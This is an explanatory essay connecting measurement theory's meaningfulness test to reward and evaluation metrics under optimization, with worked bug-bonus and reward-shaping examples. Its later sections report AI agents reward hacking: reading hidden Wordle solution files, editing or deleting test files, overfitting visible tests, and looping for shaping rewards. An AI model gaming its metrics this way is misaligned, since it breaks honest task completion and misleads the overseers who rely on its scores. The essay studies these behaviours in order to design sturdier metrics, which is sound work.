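# Which reward and evaluation metrics survive changes an optimizer can make cheaply

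## What makes a statement about a measurement meaningful?

A metric is any rule that gives a number to a behaviour, an output or a system. Examples include a chatbot's exam score and the reward that a training process gives a robot for each step it takes. People adopt a metric because it tracks something they care about, such as whether the chatbot got the answer right or the robot did the task. That underlying thing is the substance of the metric. An optimizer is whatever tries to raise the number, such as a training process, an agent or a developer choosing among models. If it can easily raise the number without changing the substance, the number stops being good evidence of the substance.

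Measurement theory, the mathematical study of how numbers represent things, began with a simpler version of this worry. The numbers on a scale depend partly on the world and partly on convention, such as where a thermometer's zero is set. A claim that is true only because of the convention carries no information about the world. Measurement theory includes a test for identifying such claims.

The modern form of the subject grew out of a dispute about loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, recounts how its 19 members debated for seven years and ended about where they had started. One member held that a law linking the strength of a sensation to the strength of its stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it means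 to add sensations. Robinson (1963), in *A Set-Theoretical Approach to Empirical Meaningfulness of Measurement Statements*, relates that the physicist Norman Campbell, a committee member, argued that virtually nothing in psychology is measurable. Campbell's model was the balance, where two bodies in one pan weigh as much as the sum of their weights, and loudness has no equivalent operation. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose own scale of loudness was the committee's test case, replied that there are several kinds of measurement and that each supports different claims.

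### From things to numbers

We can lay two straight rods side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one. When we measure length, we give each rod a number in a way that preserves these relations. The longer rod gets the larger number, and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. Mathematicians call a structure-preserving map like this a homomorphism.

In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) treat measurement as a homomorphism from a set of things and some relations among them (longer than, preferred to, born before) into numbers with relations such as "greater than". They add that the numerical relations should be simple and familiar. For any finite collection of things, it is always possible to construct some odd relation among numbers that mirrors the original one, but we learn little from doing so.

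A representation theorem lists conditions on the relations and proves that the map exists whenever the things satisfy them. Real things can fail these conditions. Suppose a listener cannot tell tone *a* from tone *b*, or *b* from *c*, but hears *a* as louder than *c*. If tones the listener cannot tell apart must get equal numbers, no assignment works, because all three tones would need the same number, but *a* would also need a larger number than *c*. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a laboratory case. When experimenters play people two sounds and ask them to produce a third whose loudness is the average of the two, the order of the sounds consistently changes the result. An ordinary average ignores order, so it cannot represent what the listeners do.

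A uniqueness theorem states how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers once a map exists. If 480 copies of a one-millimetre rod, laid end to end, match a given rod, then every valid scale must give that rod 480 times the number it gives the one-millimetre rod. The measurer can choose only the number for the small rod, which amounts to choosing a unit. So any two valid scales of length differ only by a positive factor, as metres and feet do. If the measurer only compared rods side by side and never joined them, any numbers that put the rods in the right order would be valid.

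An admissible transformation changes one valid scale into another. If *f* is a valid map from the things being measured to numbers, a function φ is admissible when φ(*f*) is also a valid map.

### Scale types

Stevens classified scales by their admissible transformations. A scale with a larger set of admissible transformations contains less information. The table uses his classification and adds the absolute scale from Suppes and Zinnes.

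| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Whether two labels match |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Order |
| Interval | *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* > 0 (positive affine) | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, calendar dates | Ratios of differences |
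| Ratio | *x′* = *ax*, with *a* > 0 | Length, mass | Ratios |
| Absolute | Only the one that leaves every number alone | People in a room | The number itself |

The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is ordinal. It gives diamond 10, ruby 9 and talc 1, based only on which mineral scratches which. Robinson quotes a remark, which Campbell found in an engineering journal, that the step from ruby to diamond is probably at least as great as the whole distance from talc to ruby. Scratch tests cannot support that comparison, because their results would be equally consistent with giving diamond 1,000.

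Luce's *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory* (1996) describes a theorem by Louis Narens and Theodore Alper that explains much of why the list of scale types is so short. If the measured attribute forms a continuum whose points are all structurally alike, and fixing some finite number of values determines the whole scale, then fixing two values is always enough. Roughly, a measurer can choose at most a zero and a unit, which leaves ratio scales, interval scales and one rarely seen type in between. Ordinal scales fall outside the theorem because no finite number of fixed values determines them. Rizza points out that the result depends on the continuum. If a modeller uses only the rational numbers, many more scale types become possible.

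### The test, with two worked cases

A statement about measurements is meaningful if its truth is the same under every admissible transformation. Suppes and Zinnes illustrate this with statements about weight. "Stendhal weighed 150" is unclear without a unit, but "Stendhal weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen" needs no unit because the ratio is the same in pounds and in kilograms.

A statement about a measurement can be meaningful but false. "Jane Austen weighed a hundred times as much as Stendhal" is meaningful because it is false in every unit. Meaningfulness is also a property of whole statements. Robinson complains that much of the argument over Stevens went wrong because people called operations such as addition meaningless on a given scale without saying which sentences they had in mind. Finally, a meaningful statement can logically imply a meaningless one. "Anna is heavier than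 Ben" is meaningful, and it implies "Anna is heavier than Ben, or Anna weighs 70". If Anna is actually lighter than Ben, the truth of the second statement depends on the unit.

The standard example of a meaningless statement is that one day was twice as hot as another. If yesterday's high was 10 °C and today's is 20 °C, today's number is twice yesterday's in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit the highs are 50 and 68, a ratio of 1.36. Under *x′* = *ax* + *b*, the ratio (*ax* + *b*)/(*ay* + *b*) equals *x*/*y* only if *b* is zero or the two temperatures are equal, so "twice as hot" depends on where the scale puts its zero. Ratios of differences stay the same, because *b* cancels in each difference and *a* cancels in the ratio. If tomorrow's high is 25 °C, the rise from yesterday to today is twice the rise from today to tomorrow in both Celsius (10 degrees against 5) and Fahrenheit (18 against 9).

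On a scale that starts at absolute zero, *b* is always zero, so ratios of temperatures become meaningful, and today is about 1.035 times as hot as yesterday. Physics needs such a scale. Robinson's example is the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which a surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Changing the unit only changes the constant, but shifting the zero breaks the proportionality, so the law can't be stated this way in Celsius.

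Ratings are more troublesome, because people average them every day. Suppose three readers grade two essays as poor, fair, good, very good or excellent, and the organisers number these grades from 1 to 5. Essay A gets three goods, while essay B gets a poor, a fair and an excellent. If the words convey only an order, the organisers can replace the 5 for "excellent" with a 10, since this keeps the grades in the same order.

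| | "Excellent" = 5 | "Excellent" = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of essay A | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Mean of essay B | 2.67 | 4.33 |
| Median of essay A | 3 | 3 |
| Median of essay B | 2 | 2 |

Assigning any number above 6 to "excellent" changes the winner by mean rating, even though no reader has changed a grade. The medians always keep their order, because applying an increasing function to the labels leaves the same grade in the middle.

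Some comparisons of means on an ordinal scale hold under every increasing relabelling. The mean equals the lowest label plus, for each step up the scale, the size of that step times the share of grades at or above the label it leads to. An increasing relabelling can give the steps any positive sizes. Essay A therefore has a higher mean than essay B under every such relabelling when A's share is at least as large as B's at every step and larger at one or more. If A's share is larger at some steps and B's at others, either essay can have the higher mean if a step where its share is larger is widened enough. In the example, A has the larger share at "fair" and "good", B has the larger share at "very good" and "excellent", and widening the last step from 1 to 6 is enough to reverse the result.

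Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, and he saw no good purpose in outlawing it. He said the practice had "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, though the averages are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. His tolerance is consistent with the formula for the mean, since that error cannot change which option has the higher average when one option leads at every step.

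Scale types also restrict how to merge scores from several judges. Luce summarises results by János Aczél and Fred Roberts about merging rules that treat all judges alike and return the common score when all agree. If each judge uses a ratio scale with their own unit, only the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, makes it meaningful to say which option has the higher merged score. Changing one judge's unit multiplies every option's geometric mean by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If the judges share a unit but each has their own zero, only the arithmetic mean makes such comparisons meaningful. If each judge has their own unit and their own zero, no rule of this kind does.

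### Objections to the test

The best-known attack is a comic story that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953, retold in Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993). A professor who holds the concession for football shirt numbers is accused of selling the freshmen unusually low ones. He objects that shirt numbers are only labels, so averaging them makes no sense. The statistician remarks that "the numbers don't know where they came from", and averages and squares them anyway to test the accusation.

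The statistician is right, but the story is a weaker objection than its fame suggests. The freshmen are complaining about the numerals themselves, and replacing a 3 with a 93 would settle the complaint. Relabelling is therefore not admissible for this question, and the average is meaningful. It would be meaningless as a statement about how well the freshmen play. Robinson cites the psychologist H. F. Kaiser, who distinguished hypotheses about a set of numbers, which need no assumption about scales, from scientific hypotheses about the things numbered. The controversy is over whether moving from the first to the second requires such an assumption.

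The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson give a better example, in which people use one number as four different scale types. At a reception, the hosts handed out raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked whether it matched her ticket, which treats the number as a label. She then remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people present, which treats it as a count. One of the statisticians held number 56 and concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order. With data on how fast people arrived, he could have used the gap of 70 tickets to estimate how much later he should have come. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that scale type depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows, and that software that requires the type first and then blocks "forbidden" statistics gets the order of work backwards.

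Velleman and Wilkinson also borrow an argument from the statistician John Tukey. An instrument with small calibration errors does not quite yield an interval scale, but treating its readings as ordinal would discard most of their information and would even rule out asking whether two populations vary equally. These arguments make a strong case against using scale types to decide which statistics are allowed, but a much weaker one against applying the test to a finished claim. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend that analysts who have reached a conclusion check whether the data can plausibly have the kind of scale it requires.

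They also point out a gap in the test, citing the psychologist Norman Anderson, who observed that duration and speed are both valid interval scales for recording a process, but that statistics computed on them may disagree. Suppose each member of two two-person teams covers 12 kilometres. The members of one team take 1 hour and 4 hours; both members of the other take 2 hours. The second team is faster by mean time, at 2 hours against 2.5, but the first is faster by mean speed, at 7.5 kilometres an hour against 6. Converting hours to minutes or kilometres to miles never changes which team is faster by either measure, so both measures pass the test, and it gives no basis for choosing between them.

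The mathematical psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov raised a more radical objection, arguing that the test rules nothing out. Any unambiguous statement that fails it will pass once the speaker writes out the constants that depend on the scale. For example, "twice as hot" can be rewritten as "today's reading minus *z* is twice yesterday's reading minus *z*", where *z* is the freezing point of water on the thermometer in use. If the two differences are 20 and 10 in Celsius, they are 36 and 18 in Fahrenheit, so the claim is true on both scales. Dzhafarov held that the requirement matters only when someone asks whether a statement follows from a given list of laws. If the statement cannot be made invariant with the constants already in those laws, it does not follow from them.

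Luce reports that he and Dzhafarov discussed the matter at length without either persuading the other. Dzhafarov seems to be right on the narrow point, since the repair always works. But the repaired sentence is about three temperatures where the original seemed to be about two, and a reader can ask why the freezing point of water should matter. Similarly, in the essay example, "B has the higher mean if excellent counts as 10" is beyond dispute, but the organisers still have to defend the 10. So even on Dzhafarov's view, the test is useful for finding constants that a speaker has left out.

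In recent philosophy, Rizza similarly argues that a modeller can use the theorems of measurement theory to work out what follows from assumptions the modeller is free to drop, such as that an attribute forms a continuum. Rizza is replying to several critics, and rejects one critic's reading of Stevens's classification as a set of rules that measurement theorists impose on working scientists. The interest in what lies behind the numbers is practical, because numerical indices in the social sciences can be manipulated arbitrarily. One may average data that carry only an order, Rizza writes, "but then again the average may be manipulated at will" by stretching or shrinking the gaps between values.

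For metrics under optimization, an important limit of invariance is that, as Luce notes, it "has bite only when" the measured structure has a good deal of symmetry, and becomes trivial when it has none. On an absolute scale, the only admissible transformation changes nothing, so every unambiguous statement passes. The number of exam questions that a chatbot answers correctly is a count, which is on an absolute scale, so "This model scored 90 out of 100" is fully meaningful, even if the model found the answer key. Luce was writing about physical laws, and the application to exam scores is an extension of the point. To catch the use of an answer key, a test has to cover changes in the things measured as well as changes in the numbers. The theory already connects the two, since *Dimensionally Invariant Numerical Laws Correspond to Meaningful Qualitative Relations* treats invariance under admissible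 transformations as equivalent to invariance under the symmetries of the measured structure.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Much of the theory about metrics under optimization uses terms from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent acts, gets a number in response, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers.

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and must bring a parcel from the centre square to the top-right corner. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's square and whether it holds the parcel. An action is something the robot can do in a state. Here, the actions are moving up, down, left or right, and picking up the parcel. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. "Go to the centre, pick up the parcel, then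 go to the top-right corner" describes a policy, and so does "toss a coin and go up or right".

The reward function gives a number to each step. Let it be 10 when the robot enters the top-right corner with the parcel and 0 for every other step, and let the run end when the robot enters that corner, with or without the parcel. The return adds up the rewards of a whole run, and it usually counts later rewards for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, and rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, the return is

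*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The quickest delivery needs four moves and one pick-up, so the reward of 10 arrives on the fifth step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56. A delivery that takes two extra steps gives a return of 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.31, so discounting makes the robot hurry. The value 10 is a convention of the kind measurement theory deals with, and how far the designer can change it harmlessly depends on the scale type of rewards.

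Suppose the designer cannot detect the parcel and instead installs a pressure mat in the top-right corner. The new reward is 10 whenever the robot steps on the mat. This reward is a proxy, a metric that the agent optimizes in place of the true objective. A robot that fetches the parcel still earns 6.56. A robot that ignores the parcel reaches the mat in four steps and earns 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. This is the highest proxy reward available, even though the run earns nothing under the true reward.

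## What does it mean for a metric to survive a cheap change?

When the robot walks to the pressure mat without the parcel, only its behaviour changes. The reward's scale is the same, so reaching the mat still gives a reward of 10. By contrast, a surveyor who converts metres to feet changes the numbers that describe the land without changing the land itself.

Classical meaningfulness deals with changes to the numerical scale, whereas gaming changes the thing measured without changing its substance. Suppose a manager counts the bug reports that a software team closes each week. An engineer who has fixed one bug can file ten reports about it, one for each screen where it appeared, and close them all. The scale hasn't changed, since a count has no unit or zero to adjust. The team's count is nine higher than if the engineer had filed one report, but the software is the same.

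The classical test does not cover moves like this, even when it is applied to optimization. *Characterizations of continuous adequate objective functions for ordinal or interval scaled data* (2026) applies it to objective functions, the quantities an analyst maximises or minimises. The best solution has to stay the best after any permitted conversion of the data, because otherwise the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Picking the essay with the higher mean grade fails this requirement, since relabelling the grades can change the winner. Picking the team with the most closed reports meets the requirement but still rewards the split.

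### Symmetries and one-way moves

Measurement theory has tools for handling changes in the things being measured, and they come from geometry. In the nineteenth century, geometers who described figures by equations found that some equations gave curves with no apparent geometric meaning. Felix Klein proposed in his Erlangen programme that a concept belongs to Euclidean geometry if and only if it stays the same under every rotation, reflection and translation of the plane. Having a right angle meets this criterion, but touching the horizontal axis doesn't, because sliding a figure upwards can change whether it touches. Many measurement theorists use essentially the same criterion to decide what is "meaningful", according to Narens (1988), in *Meaningfulness and the Erlanger program of Felix Klein*.

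A rotation of the plane is an automorphism, a one-to-one map of a structure onto itself that preserves the relations defining the structure. Under Luce's version of meaningfulness, a relation among things in any measured structure is meaningful if every automorphism preserves it. For example, in a collection with rods of every possible length, replacing each rod with one twice as long is an automorphism, because longer rods stay longer and the lengths of rods joined end to end still add up. The replacement preserves the relation "twice as long as" but not the property "one metre long". Doubling every rod changes the numbers in the same way as halving the unit, so a test on things and a test on numbers can agree.

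An automorphism can always be undone, in this case by halving every rod. Roberts (1980), in *On Luce's Theory of Meaningfulness*, argues that theorists must also consider invariance under endomorphisms. An endomorphism maps a structure into itself and preserves its relations, but it need not reach every element (MathWorld, *Endomorphism*).

Piles of identical bricks show the difference between testing a property with automorphisms and testing it with endomorphisms. A balance can compare two piles, and pushing two piles together makes a third. An automorphism has to send the smallest pile, a single brick, to itself, so it leaves every other pile unchanged too. Every property of piles therefore passes, including "weighs 1", even though the number 1 depends on the choice of unit. Doubling every pile is an endomorphism because it keeps heavier piles heavier and preserves how piles combine, but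 it isn't an automorphism because it never produces a pile with an odd number of bricks. Doubling turns the single brick into two, so "weighs 1" fails, while "weighs three times as much as" passes. Someone could object that a test that rejects "weighs 1" is too strict, because the single brick is the only pile that outweighs no other.

Agents often make one-way moves. An agent that deletes a log leaves the same empty folder whatever the log contained, and it can't restore the contents without a copy. Roberts was writing about scales, and applying the point to agents is a loose extension, because an endomorphism preserves every relation that defines the structure, while a cheap move has to preserve only the substance.

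Still, a tester should look for any change in the metric if the optimizer can undo the move, but only for a rise if it can't. A reversible move that lowers the score can be exploited because an optimizer that starts from the changed state can raise the score by undoing the move.

### The working test

Combining these ideas with how hard a change is for an optimizer to make gives a test for metrics under optimization. The test is a synthesis, not an established result of measurement theory or any other field.

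1. Fix the substance. Write down what the metric should track, in words that do not mention the metric.
2. List the moves that leave the substance as it is, including sequences of moves.
3. Attach a cost to each move for the optimizer in question.
4. Check whether any move changes the metric, or the decision based on it, by more than the move costs.

The last step compares points on a metric with hours or money, so it needs a rate of exchange. Let *M*(*x*) be the metric before a move and *M*(*y*) the metric after it. If one extra point is worth *v* to the optimizer and the move costs *c*, the move pays when

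*v* × (*M*(*y*) − *M*(*x*)) > *c*.

This comparison is itself meaningful in the classical sense, because multiplying the metric by 100 makes each point worth a hundredth as much and leaves the product the same. For a decision, such as whether a team gets a prize, the left side becomes the value of the changed decision.

A metric survives in the strict sense if no move on the list changes it. If a move changes the metric too little to justify the effort, the optimizer has no incentive to make it, but only while the move still takes that much effort.

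The idea of weighing the gain from a change against the effort it takes comes from strategic classification, the study of how people respond to rules that classify them. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) give a definition of gaming that is close to that of a cheap change. Informally, a person games a prediction by changing it without changing the quality it is meant to predict, whereas an improvement raises that quality.

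Perrier (2025) argues in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that a measurement theory for AI should likewise specify which transformations preserve meaning and comparisons across AI systems.

Researchers already use a similar test in experiments. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a model's response a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. When the loophole is a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, the experimenters swap in a wrong hint and check whether the model fails. When the loophole is in the grader, they grade the same response again with a sound one. This procedure classifies responses the model has already produced, whereas the working test tries to find the weakness before anyone exploits it. Both need a way to judge correct answers that does not depend on the loophole.

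### Closing bugs, with numbers

Suppose a team earns $30 for each bug it closes, on top of wages, and its time is worth $60 an hour. The bonus is meant to track how many of the bugs that users could have encountered on Monday are gone by Friday. In a week when the team works honestly, it fixes four bugs, each with one report.

The company could count reports closed, distinct bugs closed, or bugs confirmed fixed. When it counts distinct bugs, all the reports resolved by a single fix count once. A bug is confirmed fixed when a tester from outside the team repeats the failing steps on the old and new versions a week later and checks that the failure has gone. The honest week scores 4 on all three metrics.

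The table shows what three moves add to each metric. None of them changes the substance.

| Move | Cost | Reports closed | Distinct bugs closed | Bugs confirmed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the report of one fixed bug into ten | $15 | +9 ($270) | 0 | 0 |
| Close a report without fixing anything | $2 | +1 ($30) | +1 ($30) | 0 |
| Add a small bug, report it and remove it | $20 | +1 ($30) | +1 ($30) | +1 ($30) |

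Counting reports fails badly because the team can earn $270 with fifteen minutes of typing. Counting distinct bugs removes the gain from splitting reports, but the team can still close a report without fixing the bug. Using the outside tester prevents that too.

The planted bug gets past all three. The tester will find a real failure in the old version and a real repair in the new one, even though the bug never reaches a user and the software ends the week the same as it would have without it. The move earns $30 for $20 of work. The confirmed count would survive the move if a colleague had to review every change, raising the cost to $45, or if the company cut the bonus to $15.

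A change can move a metric without changing the decision based on it. Suppose the company drops the payment per bug and gives $500 to any team that reaches ten confirmed bugs. One planted bug takes the count from 4 to 5 and wins nothing. Six planted bugs cost $120 and win the prize, so the list of changes has to include sequences. If the prize depended on the count of reports instead, a single split would take the team from 4 to 13, enough to win.

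Counting distinct bugs also requires a rule for when two reports describe the same one. The CVE Program, which assigns identifiers to software vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, had to write such a rule. Its *CVE Counting Rules* determine how many vulnerabilities a report contains, starting with whether each can be fixed independently. Its *Process to Correct Counting Issues* covers merging identifiers when one vulnerability has received several.

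A later rule, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, forbids assigning separate identifiers to products that are vulnerable because they share the same code. If the assigner is uncertain whether they share it, the rule recommends separate identifiers. That may be a sensible default for a catalogue, but a team paid per identifier could easily earn more by keeping the assigner uncertain.

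### Who decides what counts as substance?

The bug example was easy because the substance was stipulated. In real cases, people disagree about what the substance is. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair failing computer systems, places deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a durable fix in its highest band of suspicious behaviour. If the substance is a sound system, restarting a crashed server every night is gaming. But a shop on its busiest day of the year may want the server running within a minute and the cause found the next week, in which case a restart does what the shop needs.

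Tests written for programming problems raise similar doubts. *EvilGenie* (2025) describes an agent that edits the test file of an ambiguous problem so that all correct outputs pass. The edit changes the metric but arguably brings it closer to what it is meant to measure, and *EvilGenie* notes that the edit could be benign or even desirable. Another agent might delete the test files after its solution has already passed. The metric survives because the deletion doesn't affect the score, though most people would not want an agent to do this. Because the working test applies only to metrics, a metric can pass it even when the agent behaves badly.

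One way to handle doubtful cases is to count only the clear ones. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit only when the agent carries out an action whose purpose is clear from its commands, such as sweeping through a generator's private seeds. The agent's stated reasoning can support a finding but is not required, because models vary widely in how much reasoning they state. The benchmark excludes eleven borderline cases, including a brief edit to a local build script, and lists them separately in the published data. This makes the count easier to defend and lets readers judge the borderline cases for themselves.

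Two AI judges often agree about what counts as reward hacking, but they agree less when the evidence is spread across the agent's work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A Claude judge and a GPT judge agreed on about 97% of runs for tasks with overlapping entities and 98% for tasks with near-duplicate data, but agreement fell to 86% on classification tasks with no signal to find. Both judges called 41 of these classification runs hacking, and in all 41 the evidence came from the course of the agent's work and wasn't directly visible in the code it submitted. High agreement also doesn't show that the judges are right, since both can share a mistaken idea of reward hacking.

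Some disagreements about whether a change is gaming or improvement are about facts. Miller and colleagues describe a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants who find out contribute more. The extra work is improvement if contributing builds skill, but gaming if skill leads people to contribute and contributing does not build it. Nobody can tell which from the contributions alone. Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that reward improvement requires solving a non-trivial problem of causal inference. That result bears directly on the second step of the working test, where someone has to say which moves leave the substance as it is.

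A tester who skips the causal analysis will tend to mistake real improvement for gaming. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) observes that earlier research treated every strategic response as gaming and tried to suppress it, even though a student who studies harder to get into a school becomes a better candidate. Surprise is also weak evidence of gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems did something their developers had not expected, from admired discoveries to exploits, and stresses that the same optimization process produces both. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line where convention called for the third or fourth, and players watching thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was brilliant, and because winning under the rules is the whole point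 of Go, a strange way of winning leaves no gap between the metric and the goal.

Other disagreements are about whose purposes count. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and cite work arguing that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) presents a method for ranking organisations by how prone they are to gaming, with a case study of upcoding in Medicare, the US health insurance programme, where exaggerated diagnoses bring higher payments. The method assumes that gaming explains all the differences in behaviour it compares, so it ignores factors such as quality of care. The paper also warns that powerful institutions could use accusations of gaming against people less able to answer them.

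No formal test can remove the choice of what counts as the substance and whose purposes it reflects. The person applying the test can write down both before seeing which changes the optimizer makes. That at least prevents them from redefining the substance later to excuse a system they favour or condemn one they dislike.

### Cheap for whom?

How easy a move is depends on which optimizer makes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on the word-guessing game Wordle and hid a file containing the solution at six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level the file was trivial to reach, and at the hardest it was encrypted and buried in a dense tree of folders. Five models each played 30 games at every level. The average rate of hacking fell steadily as the file became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, read the file every time at the easiest level and never at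 any harder one.

A little concealment was enough for the metric to survive those two models, but it didn't fully stop the others. The hacking rate alone doesn't show whether a model was unable to find the file or unwilling to search for it. The difference matters for predicting what a more capable successor will do, because it would be able to find the file and might be willing to search for it.

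Stronger optimizers sometimes game a metric less. *SpecBench* (2026) measured reward hacking in coding agents as the gap between their scores on tests they could see and on held-out tests, and found a smaller gap in stronger models. Weak and strong models alike scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the held-out ones. Even the strongest still had some gap. Weak models may fit their code to the visible tests because they can't build the program properly, something strong models can often do.

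An evaluator therefore has to compare the effort of gaming a metric with the effort of honest work. An engineer who needs four hours to fix a real bug has a reason to plant one in twenty minutes. An AI agent that can fix real bugs in two minutes has little reason to spend twenty on a fake, at least until it runs out of real bugs. But if the agent can plant and remove a bug for 50 cents, the confirmed count no longer survives at any bonus above 50 cents, even though the $45 cost of doing so protected it against the human team. An evaluator who relies on these costs has to estimate them again for each new optimizer.

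### Metrics that survive everything

A metric that gives every team a 7 passes the working test whatever moves are available and however easy they are, but it is useless. Logic has an exact counterpart, where requiring invariance under every change leaves almost nothing to express. *All you ever wanted to know about meaningfulness* (Suppes, 2006) draws on a theorem by Alfred Tarski and Steven Givant that only four relations between pairs of things are invariant under every possible reshuffling of the things: the relation that always holds, the one that never holds, identity, and difference.

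An empty list of moves causes the opposite problem, because every metric passes. Narens describes the same failure in Klein's criterion. When a structure's only automorphism is the one that changes nothing, as with the piles of bricks, the criterion counts every concept as meaningful. Einstein's 1916 general theory of relativity described a space-time of this kind, and it was undeniably geometric. According to Narens, this ended the Erlangen programme's use as the standard for what is geometric. Narens's later work adds conditions on how a concept is defined, and Suppes agrees that such cases need more than invariance.

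Suppose the moves on the list take no effort and can turn any situation into any other with the same substance. A metric then survives exactly when its value depends only on the substance. A metric that always equals 7 survives, so survival alone doesn't make a metric useful. A useful metric must also rise as the substance improves.

All three bug counts normally rise by one when an engineer fixes a real bug. The confirmed count rises slightly less reliably, because a tester may be unable to reproduce an intermittent bug, so the team that fixes it may get no credit.

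## When can an agent collect reward by going in circles?

A robot that earns a reward only when it delivers a parcel may wander for a long time before it earns anything, and until then it has little to learn from. Trainers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple actions. However, an agent can sometimes collect the smaller rewards over and over without getting nearer to the goal.

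Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing none on the rest.

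Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar failure with a soccer robot. Its designers want it to score and add a reward for getting the ball. Touching the ball repeatedly then earns more reward than scoring, so the robot "vibrates" beside the ball and never shoots. A smaller bonus might fix this, but Parr warns that the right balance is hard to find in practice.

The best-known loop of this kind came from a game's own score rather than an added shaping bonus. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It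 caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

### A bonus for every step closer

Suppose an agent stands on a straight path, two steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 3 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal gives a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

Now add a bonus of 1 for each step that brings the agent closer, with no charge for stepping back. Walking straight earns 1 on the first step and 1 + 3 on the second, so the return is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. An agent that steps forward and back forever earns the bonus on every other step:

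1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The agent does better by never arriving. Without the bonus, the same shuffling would have earned nothing.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures to the form of the added reward and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

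*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares the potential to a landscape over the states. The agent gains reward when it moves uphill and loses it when it moves downhill, apart from a correction for discounting. The theorem is that adding the shaping reward *F* leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

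To see why, add up the extra rewards over a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(*s*₂) in the second cancels with the third, and so on. Mathematicians call a sum like this telescoping. After *n* steps, only two terms remain:

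γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues, so the shaped return of any endless run is its original return minus Φ(*s*₀). The agent cannot choose where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount and the policies keep their order. A nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal by the same margin, which is more than the theorem requires.

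According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a similar result under the name "transformation method" in 1975, before Ng and colleagues.

In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −2 at the start, −1 halfway and 0 at the goal. The agent now gets 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 for the first step forward, and 1 for the second on top of the 3 for reaching the goal. It loses 0.8 if it steps back from the halfway point.

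| Behaviour | No added reward | 1 per step closer | Φ = −distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 2.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Shuttle forever | 0 | 5.26 | 2 |
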